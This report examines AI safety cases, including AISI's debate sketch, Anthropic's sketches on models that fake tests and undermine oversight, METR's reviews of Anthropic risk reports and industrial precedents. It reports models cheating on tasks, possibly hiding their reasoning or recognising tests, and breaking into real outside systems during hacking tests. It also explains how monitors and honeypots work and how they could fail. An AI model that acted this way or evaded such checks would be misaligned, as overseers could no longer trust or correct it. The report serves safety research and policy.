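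AISI also launched a fund for alignment research with over £15 million in July 2025, according to *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, as the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported. Part of the fund's agenda, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, covers the question of when methods that use weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems have desirable equilibria, which the second claim of the debate sketch also raises.

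This is the clearest case of a sketch contributing to research funding, but the sketch's influence is easy to overstate. The fund covers alignment research in general, so its size doesn't measure that influence. The interest in debate also came before the sketch. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, had proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, and Brown-Cohen was already working on the new rules when the team wrote it. The alignment team said that its problems were "not novel to the safety case sketch", and that the sketch had instead made clear exactly what each problem was and what a solution could assume.

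Writing the sketch changed at least one team member's opinion. In reply to a reader, they wrote that exploration hacking now looked like a larger part of the problem, which was encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

### Anthropic's three sketches

In 2024, Anthropic published three safety case sketches for a hypothetical model that might be able to fake its test results and undermine the people and systems overseeing it. It did this to get feedback and set research priorities. Anthropic invented all the evidence in the sketches and assumed that the experiments had turned out well.

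The first sketch relied on interpretability. Researchers would break the model's internal activity into "features", identify those linked to deception or harmful plans, and end any session that activated the most worrying ones. They would also manipulate a feature linked to truth so that the model treated a test as real use, and see whether its behaviour changed. One weakness is that a feature for harmful intent might also activate when the model writes about a fictional villain.

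The second sketch relied on control. The developer would limit where people used the model and have a weaker, trusted model check its outputs. Alternatively, the developer would test the model with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to do harm. Honeypots work only if the model can't tell them from real situations, some of which could involve book-length material.

The third sketch dealt with the incentives in training. The developer would give the model a private space for reasoning and prompt it until it deceived people between 10% and 90% of the time. The developer would then measure whether training rewarded deceptive answers more highly than honest ones, and whether deception became more common during training. A good result would show only that this training doesn't make a model more deceptive, so a model that deceived people 1% of the time beforehand might continue to do so.

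In its post, Anthropic said that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, credited AISI with several rounds of feedback, and called the exercise invaluable for planning. Bowman was less enthusiastic the following year. He said that Anthropic had written a couple of detailed cases for hypothetical models, and that working on a real one had changed the team's focus "quite dramatically". Writing a case about a hypothetical company would not uncover neglected file permissions, for example.

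One precaution in the sketches also seems not to have carried over into practice. The hypothetical developer avoids training a model against any measurement that its safety case will need, because the model might learn to hide what the measurement is meant to detect. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in its pilot report that training had probably made Opus 4's written reasoning less revealing. The sketches were explicitly not commitments, but a developer that finds such a rule while sketching should tell the people who run training about it.

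### Failures too rare to test for

Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 framework, says thinking about safety cases helped him better understand how to reduce AI risks. His example is a failure that is too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation in a million. A test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing this, but in ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times.

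Clymer worried that if an argument persuaded one copy of a model to turn hostile, that copy could repeat the argument to other copies. Because they are the same model, the argument would probably work on them too, and soon all of them would be hostile. He concluded that developers may need a varied population of AI models whose faults aren't correlated, and that few people were working on this.

The benefit could be large. If an argument that turns one model has an independent 20% chance of turning each of four others, it turns all four only 0.16% of the time. But independence is hard to achieve when models learn from similar data. It is also hard to check, because the failures are too rare for ordinary tests to show whether two models share them. Researchers would probably have to produce such failures deliberately and see whether they spread to other models.

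### Problems with the cases themselves

Sketching also exposes gaps in the method of writing safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety*, set out open questions of this kind, and AISI's summary of the paper lists the main ones:

- How should a developer word the top claim?
- Which notation suits frontier AI best?
- How can anyone quantify confidence in an argument?
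- How far does an argument or a test for one system apply to another?

The summary adds questions that recur in safety case sketches: how far to rely on capability tests, whether testers are getting a model's best performance, and whether future models might deliberately underperform. These questions matter even to a developer that never writes a safety case, because it will still use the tests to decide what to release.

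### Whether the argument decides the research

A researcher who drafts a sketch chooses an argument before finding the gaps in it, so the gaps may reflect that argument more than AI safety in general. Pfau hopes that the same sub-problems would still matter if researchers replaced debate with another method of oversight. Similarly, according to Anthropic's post, a topic that is hard to address in one sketch is likely to be hard under any strategy. Comparing the four sketches is a rough way to check this.

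| Problem | Debate | Interpretability | Control | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that hold back in training or tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic misaligned models to test methods on | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Tests that a model can't tell from real use | For high-stakes uses | Yes | Yes | |
| Systematic errors by human judges | Yes | | | |
| Written reasoning that doesn't match the model's real reasoning | | | | Yes |

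Work on models that hold back looks useful whichever argument developers end up making. Work on the rules of debate is less certain to be useful, because debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the benefit hasn't carried over to cases where they had little or no such advantage.

Safety case sketches can also all miss the same research gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for beginning with a finished model. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because its central evidence concerns a training method. But it starts from a pretrained model, and Anthropic's incentives sketch assumes that somebody has already shown such a model not to be deceptive. Neither sketch would lead a funder to support research on pretraining, so someone would have to sketch a case that begins earlier.

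### Research that developers might not use

A sketch describes what a careful developer would do, and those measures can be expensive. In the debate sketch, the company isolates a whole datacentre, resets it after each run and subjects every action to debate. Anthropic concedes in its post that control could cost a developer revenue or delay a release, even when there is no concrete evidence that the model is dangerous.

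Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks that safety researchers focus far too much on situations where developers are willing to adopt costly and inconvenient measures. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt worries about tests that could support a safety case if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's actions if they went badly. He prefers work that could also produce clear evidence of danger.

AISI's team treats cost as a research problem, and says theoretical methods aren't useful without efficient ways to carry them out. For each gap, a funder can also ask whether a partial solution would help a developer that adopted nothing else from the sketch. A test for exploration hacking would help, because any developer could run it on its own models, whereas a better proof about debate would help only developers that train their models by debate.

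### Missing basic science

In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, Lucas Teixeira and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where risk assessments rest on a mature science. AI has no equivalent science, so someone writing a safety case can't model the system from well-founded assumptions or say how uncertain the result is. On this view, solving the problems on a sketch's list one at a time may not be enough, because researchers lack the concepts for describing what a model is doing. Teixeira and colleagues still think safety cases could help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together.

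A reader of AISI's agenda argued that the method works best for vague ideas that are small enough to define precisely before anyone uses them. "Systematic human error" may be too big, because almost any error is systematic given a detailed enough model of people. The reader thought researchers would also need ways to build up such concepts gradually, or to take them from other systems that have learned them.

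AISI seems to share some of this concern. It says the field needs something like the concept of entropy, which made information theory far more tractable. A funder can't write a precise problem statement for a concept nobody has thought of yet, so funders who rely on sketches should set aside part of their budgets for research that doesn't fit any sketch.

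## Outside review and updating after release

Developers mostly judge their own safety cases, and they are badly placed to do it. Psychologists distinguish reasoning that aims for an accurate answer from reasoning that aims for a particular one. Barrett and colleagues worry that people who write a safety case for their own company's model slip into the second kind, trying to show that the model is safe instead of finding out whether it is. Even an honest team that expects its model to be bad at hacking may cite a test whose designers had already assumed that AI systems lack the skill.

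Barrett and colleagues compare someone writing a safety case to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. The UK AI Security Institute describes a loop with a similar division of work, in which a writer makes the case, a red team looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker judges the result. The decision-maker should see the red team's objections as well as the final text, which may not show how thoroughly the case was challenged.

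### Three rounds of challenge

Barrett and colleagues suggest three rounds of challenge. First, the team that wrote the case attacks its own argument, for example by supposing the case is wrong and asking what the most likely reason would be. Next, experts from elsewhere in the organisation who didn't help write the case challenge it. Finally, outsiders such as evaluation organisations, government agencies or independent researchers do the same. The team revises the case after each round and records any doubt it can't resolve.

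In the database example, the team itself might remember the backup folder. The head of databases, who didn't write the case, would be more likely to know about the maintenance scripts. An outsider might ask why the company tested its reviewers only in a trial they knew about. Doing the internal rounds first also leaves outsiders more time for doubts that insiders are unlikely to raise.

There isn't much evidence that outside review works, but Barrett and colleagues cite a promising example from missile defence. Reviewers found that a system could launch a missile by accident, and one of the people involved thought they caught the problem partly because they weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

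### A checklist that exposed a mistake

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews are the fullest public record of outsiders challenging an AI developer's safety argument. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and sample data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

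Much of METR's judgement depended on facts it couldn't observe, so it wrote down ten assumptions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, with a short explanation. It called this an assurance checklist. Some of the assumptions were:

- Nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- The model had no unusual tools or abilities that METR hadn't heard about.
- The model didn't do enough hidden computation between words to reason about complicated matters.
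- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in its training.
- There was no known reason for its written reasoning to look more innocent than it was.

The answers are confidential. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, and arranged to interview employees who hadn't, to compare their accounts with the company's. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

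The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The checklist alone had not prompted Anthropic to check its first answer, which seems to have come from a misunderstanding inside the company.

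METR agreed that the risk was low, but it still had three significant and nine minor objections to the final version, down from six significant and seventeen minor. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad aim needn't be complex. Training might teach a model not to write such an aim down, or to recognise a test without reasoning about it. If so, the company's behaviour tests would be less reassuring than they looked.

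Another objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of two threat pathways, sabotaging important experiments and corrupting the training data of later models. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that without any, existing models might be capable of sabotage. The argument therefore depended on safeguards that Anthropic hadn't named. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A developer needs the same information to decide which mitigations to protect.

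To reduce risk, METR mainly advised against unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, and Anthropic proposed steps toward this for its next models. METR also suggested removing discussions of scheming from the training data, so that a model would have to work out such strategies by itself. To improve the evidence, METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

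### Right conclusions, weak evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers Opus 4.6. METR again saw the full text of Anthropic's report, including five passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted three of the report's four general claims and was uncertain about the other, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

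METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for the limits of the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally given a more worrying answer and changed it after Anthropic contacted them.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined this survey more closely, using the questions and follow-up details that Anthropic shared. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted this person as a "no". The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen employees had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have looked the same, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

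METR recommended adding a survey option such as "below 1%", surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to track earlier signs of faster progress, such as more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's argument had a gap because it ruled out only full automation of research. Progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the experiments while people chose the direction.

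METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in both reviews. In the second, it said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It was reassured by its own tests and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so a developer that wants to make the same argument before its next release will need better tests.

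The March review contained most of the advice on mitigations:

- Extend automatic monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it.
- Use several different AI models for important checks, such as scanning training tasks for incentives to seek power, and have people verify the results.
- Appoint red teams to attack the monitoring and the code review.
- Keep some behaviour tests that nobody may use to improve the model.

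METR also wanted Anthropic to restore the pilot's claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. The argument about sabotage at other developers depends on their use of Claude being limited, and their safeguards might be weaker.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic should say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require. Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, the test of whether a model can do harm unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 would probably have scored lower without them. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic had chosen a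 SHADE-Arena score as the warning sign for one of the claims its argument depends on.

### Just below a factor of two

The dispute over the August 2026 risk report concerned the wording of a result. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

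In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's later estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that range extends both below and above two, it doesn't clearly place the company on either side of two. A developer whose threshold triggers extra safeguards should therefore decide in advance to act once the range includes the threshold. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future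 models rather than on what it had observed.

### What reviewers can't check

Anthropic has had some control over what METR could publish, and the terms have changed from one review to the next.

| Published | Subject | Time taken | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Ten weeks | Read it before publication and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Three weeks | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
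| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Seven weeks | Could redact or veto, and did neither |
| November 2026 | August report and the pace of research | Eleven weeks | Could redact, but METR could say that it had |

Redactions need not weaken a review. In 2025, METR checked each one and told the public that they were justified. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review of the August report, so readers have to trust METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help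 other companies go faster.

METR also has to take many answers on trust. In 2025 it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into training, and in 2026 it saw only summaries of the company's conversations with the five employees. The misunderstanding about training was found because Anthropic was willing to look for its own mistake. The same questions would probably not expose a company trying to mislead.

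In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This should reduce the need to trust Anthropic, since METR can check for itself. But Anthropic still decides whether to grant the access, which it could not do in an audit required by law.

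Outside review is also slow. METR's November review covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July, and the company had finished training at least two more by the time the review came out. Reviewers could save time by examining the parts that carry over between models, such as monitoring and the security of test environments, before a new model is ready. When something goes wrong, a developer can't wait for an outside review. The hypothetical developer in the misuse example promised to correct problems within a month, but three of METR's four reviews took longer.

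A reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may also overlook a threat that the developer left out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### When to reopen a case

Developers should reopen a safety case if the model gains a capability that any claim in the case assumes it lacks. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the AI research and development work that Anthropic measured. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction, with people overseeing it. By August the figure was 26%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An argument written in February that relied on researchers doing most of the work themselves would have needed checking well before a year had passed.

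When a safeguard fails, the developer has to correct its past claims as well as its current ones. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk estimate for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering that its biological classifiers hadn't covered some platforms for eleven months. A developer should also look for other claims that rely on the same safeguard, or on whatever process failed to detect that it was off.

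Model updates are harder to judge because small changes may not matter. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to be unlikely to have new dangerous goals. After seeing private details of the training, METR thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer much assurance about Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model without telling it. The database company could ask its supplier for notice of changes, or for the right to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the new one.

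Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for such updates. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and it has four supports:

- The developer made the change through a controlled process and can undo it.
- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Measurements from real use stay within limits set in advance.
- Records show who checked and approved the revised case.

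The second support is weak when the tests are small. Suppose the database company updates its agent and repeats the trial with 200 faults typical of the new version, and its reviewers miss 7 faults instead of 3. The increase is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time. But a 3.5% miss rate puts the yearly risk at 0.0035, above the limit of 0.002. The company should compare the new result with the 2% miss rate at which its top claim fails, as well as with the old result.

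### Connecting claims to live measurements

Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, in which developers connect claims to measurements from the running system and re-examine a claim when a measurement is bad. Lee and colleagues build on this idea. They call the measurements safety performance indicators and want developers to link each one to a claim and set acceptable limits beforehand.

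The most obvious indicator for the database company, the number of record-destroying faults in the agent's code, could be slow to reveal a wrong assumption. The company assumed 1 such fault in 10,000 changes, but the agent makes only 1,000 changes a year. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the company would have a 37% chance of seeing no such fault all year.

Minor faults are more common, so they can give an earlier warning. Suppose reviewers normally catch five a month, and the company reopens its case if they catch ten or more in a month. This would happen by chance about once every two and a half years. If the true rate doubled, the company would have a 54% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance within two. The indicator only works if minor and serious faults tend to rise together, so the company should include that as a side-claim and test it.

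Anthropic's figures for August 2026 are an example of live measurements at a large developer. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. Business Today reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, and that a second system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Checking every action is much broader coverage than the 10% that METR criticised in March, but the two figures may describe different tools, and there is no public evidence that METR's advice caused the change.

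These numbers show that the monitor is running, but not how much it misses. If the share of blocked decisions fell by half next month, the agents might be misbehaving less or hiding it better. Staged incidents would help to show which.

### Tests that were not isolated

Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation and had assumed the tests were isolated, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

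A false assumption like this distorts priorities because it puts a zero into the risk calculation. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 hacking tests a year, a mistake connects 1 in 1,000 of them to the internet, and the model attacks a real system in 1 in 100 of the connected tests. The table compares three possible safeguards, using invented figures for how well they work.

| Safeguard | Real attacks a year, if the developer assumes isolation | Real attacks a year, in fact |
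|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1 |
| Check the network before each test, catching 90% of mistakes | 0 | 0.01 |
| Train the model to stop when its surroundings look real, preventing half of attacks | 0 | 0.05 |
| Monitor the tests and interrupt half of attacks | 0 | 0.05 |

While the developer believes the isolation works, all three safeguards seem worthless and it plans no work on them. Once it learns that the isolation doesn't work, the network check becomes the best of the three on this pathway, and probably also the cheapest.

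The incidents also affect other parts of a safety case. Developers test dangerous abilities assuming that nothing in the test can hurt anyone. They may also give less weight to bad behaviour if the model seemed to know it was being tested, but that reasoning fails if a model can mistake the real world for a test. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

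The explanation a developer accepts for an incident determines which safeguard it works on. Anthropic had earlier told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company later retreated from this claim and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the letter better. Network checks would be enough if the configuration were the whole problem, but they prevent nothing when agents have internet access as part of their ordinary work, as many do. Training a model to stop when it may be affecting real systems would help in those cases too, so it should rank higher than it does in the table.

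The newsletter AI/TLDR (2026) attributes the higher misalignment risk rating after the incidents to uncertainty rather than a failed test. That reading looks too mild given the September assessment, because by then the company had found evidence about how its models behave as well as reason to trust its tests less.

None of the ten assumptions on METR's 2025 checklist was about whether test environments were isolated. The omission is understandable, because METR wrote the checklist mainly to find out whether the model was more capable or more deceptive than it appeared. METR has since begun a separate investigation of the hacking incidents. Reviewers of future cases can add isolation to their checklists. They should also ask for the results of an attempted outside connection from each test environment, because Anthropic would have sincerely confirmed that its environments were isolated.

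## How safety cases have worked in other industries

Developers have written safety cases for real AI models only since 2025, which is too short a time to show whether the practice prevents harm. Older industries have used them for decades. British offshore oil has some of the best figures, because the regulator evaluated safety cases soon after they became compulsory.

### North Sea oil after Piper Alpha

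On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Workers had restarted a pump after maintenance, and it leaked flammable vapour. As Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, the detailed rules of the time encouraged oil companies to comply with each rule and gave them little reason to study each platform's particular risks.

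Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator write a safety case, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. Operators had to show that they had reduced the risk of a major accident as low as reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was a crime to run an installation unless HSE, the safety regulator, had accepted its case. Baily (1996), an HSE official, counted 225 accepted cases for existing installations and no refusals in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, but added that HSE had accepted many of them only after operators promised major improvements.

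HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that 16 oil companies and three drilling companies spent or planned to spend almost £1 billion on those improvements between 1992 and 1995. Researchers at Aberdeen University collected the figures.

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Temporary refuges, where workers can shelter from fire and smoke | 202 |
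| Moving living quarters, or building separate ones | 121 |
| Valves that cut off the flow of oil and gas | 78 |
| Gas detection | 70 |
| Fire protection | 42 |
| Evacuation, escape and rescue | 28 |
| Other work on the installations | 240 |
| Writing the safety cases | 135 |
| Safety management, staff and training | 57 |

The companies spent almost six pounds on physical changes for every pound they spent on writing safety cases. The two largest named items protect people from smoke, which killed many of the workers who had gathered in the living quarters on Piper Alpha.

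However, the same companies had already spent £465 million on emergency shutdown valves between 1988 and 1992, more than on any item in the table. They did so because a separate 1989 regulation required it. A regulator can require a safeguard it knows is missing, so a safety case is more useful for finding safeguards that nobody has thought to require.

### How much safer the platforms became

HSE found 13 safety cases with usable estimates of risk before and after the planned work. By these estimates, the work would cut expected deaths across the installations from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. But operators also found ways to cut the risk by more than half on the newest installation, which had started production in 1993, when the industry already knew that safety cases were coming.

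The operators and their contractors calculated these figures rather than counting actual deaths, and some of the work was still unfinished. HSE warned that part of the reduction came from changes companies had made for commercial reasons. Its comparison still has some value because errors that affect both estimates tend to cancel out.

The regulator's reviews had a smaller direct effect. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 588 formal queries about issues that would or might block acceptance of their safety cases. In a limited sample, about 10% led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced only clarifications or extra information. Some improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines, and another agreed to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. One rig owner, unable to show that the risks were tolerable, withdrew its case and stopped offering the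 rig for work in Britain. HSE thought the prospect of a review might have mattered as much as the review itself, since operators tried to fix problems before submitting their cases.

Managers were mostly positive. The Aberdeen researchers interviewed 78 people at 25 companies, and many of the interviewees thought changes in attitudes and procedures had mattered more than new equipment. Of the 21 companies that had to write safety cases, nine said the regulations had directly changed how they managed safety, and ten credited Cullen's report instead. The companies could quantify less than £20 million in financial benefits, while the estimated cost to the industry was £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. All of them said there were other benefits they couldn't quantify.

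In a separate survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the cases, and few had taken part in preparing one. Their confidence is weak evidence that the platforms had become safer.

Acheampong and colleagues looked for the effect in data on oil and gas leaks, which can cause fires and explosions. They found that the number of leaks fell by 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% in total, after they allowed for an installation's age, type, location and water depth. But their data start after the regulations took effect and cover only British waters, where every installation needed a safety case. The trend was also no longer statistically significant when they added the oil price to the model. Prices rose over much of the period, so the model may be unable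 to separate their effect from that of time. The study therefore can't show that safety cases were the reason leaks became rarer.

Baily described what could go wrong after HSE accepted a safety case. Project teams on land had written most of the cases with consultants, who left after acceptance. Workers offshore found the documents hard to relate to their jobs, and daily practice could easily drift from the commitments in the case. HSE inspectors had already used their legal powers to make an operator keep one of its commitments.

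### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had finished 18 months earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

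About 40% of the risks in the case still lacked a proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and nobody had dealt with the missing fire suppression. The ministry nevertheless accepted the case as complete at a slide presentation. A rule against signing off a case while a potentially catastrophic hazard was still open would have prevented that acceptance.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to the way people had produced the case:

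- They assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.
- They didn't involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, very few of whom knew that the safety case existed.
- They gave insufficient weight to the aircraft's history. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, because people had come to see them as normal.

The case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, so outside review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was right. Cullen had heard the same complaint about the railways during the inquiry that led to his 2001 report on a London train crash.

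Haddon-Cave recommended that the military write its safety cases itself instead of paying contractors to. Each type of aircraft would have one short case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks, and front-line crews would have a major role in writing it. In December 2009, he welcomed the Ministry of Defence's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The proposed name, "Risk Case", didn't last, and ministry guidance still uses "Safety Case" and describes the concept as best practice. Feakins and colleagues report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry rejected risk cases.

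### Paper safety

The Nimrod case was an extreme example of "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that reassure people without making the system safer. Consultants wrote long reports, partly because length seemed to justify their large fees. The reports gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader couldn't tell which mitigations mattered most. Haddon-Cave also cites Kelly's warning about the "apologetic" safety case, written to explain away an awkward fault because redesigning the system would be too expensive.

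A regulator can make the problem worse. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* describes British operators who increasingly read "as low as reasonably practicable" as "as low as the regulator will permit". An operator that thinks this way spends money on whatever it expects the inspector to accept, even when the same money would reduce more risk elsewhere.

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the more basic criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a conclusion and discount evidence against it, because they ask engineers to show that a system is safe. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could be dangerous. On this view, even a careful and honest safety case can do harm, because it leads engineers to search for evidence of safety rather than danger.

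Wilkinson replied that Leveson hadn't made a comprehensive case against safety cases, relied too heavily on the Nimrod, and made a claim that the published North Sea data contradict. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accepted in 2020 that some criticisms are credible, but argued that others rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. Despite the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

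These replies don't quite answer Leveson. The North Sea figures suggest that platforms became safer, but not that safety cases worked better than a direct search for hazards would have. Defeaters are a better answer, because they require engineers to look for reasons the argument may be wrong, which brings safety cases close to what Leveson was asking for. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether engineers will look hard for doubts when their employer wants a favourable conclusion, and that depends on who does the looking. The crews who flew and repaired the Nimrod had good reason to look hard, because their lives were at risk.

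### What practitioners say

Studies of the people who write and review safety cases are small. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people and interviewed nine of them for 45 minutes to an hour each. The nine included developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US certifying agency, and they worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft.

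Seven of the nine participants said that a safety case helps people communicate, for instance when a manufacturer explains its design to an assessor. Only three said that writing one makes a team think more rigorously about safety. In a follow-up survey, the participants rated the two benefits equally important, at 3.86 out of 5. One analyst said that writing an argument down exposes assumptions that nobody has checked. More rigorous thinking is the benefit that matters most for finding missing mitigations.

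They rated the difficulty of navigating large cases as the greatest problem, followed by keeping a case up to date as the software changes. Some also worried that a manufacturer could leave out awkward topics. Seven of them advised starting the case early and updating it often. Their ratings shouldn't carry much weight, because the averages fit seven survey replies better than nine. With seven, one person changing one answer by a point would move an average by 0.14.

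For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. They recruited the interviewees through professional contacts, so the sample may favour people who think well of the practice. The interviewees most often gained confidence by having colleagues review the case, raising defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred these methods to calculating confidence. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that depended on who did the assessment.

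Both studies describe what experienced people believe, and neither measured whether a safety case led to a better set of mitigations. Habli and colleagues found little empirical evidence on what benefits safety cases deliver.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

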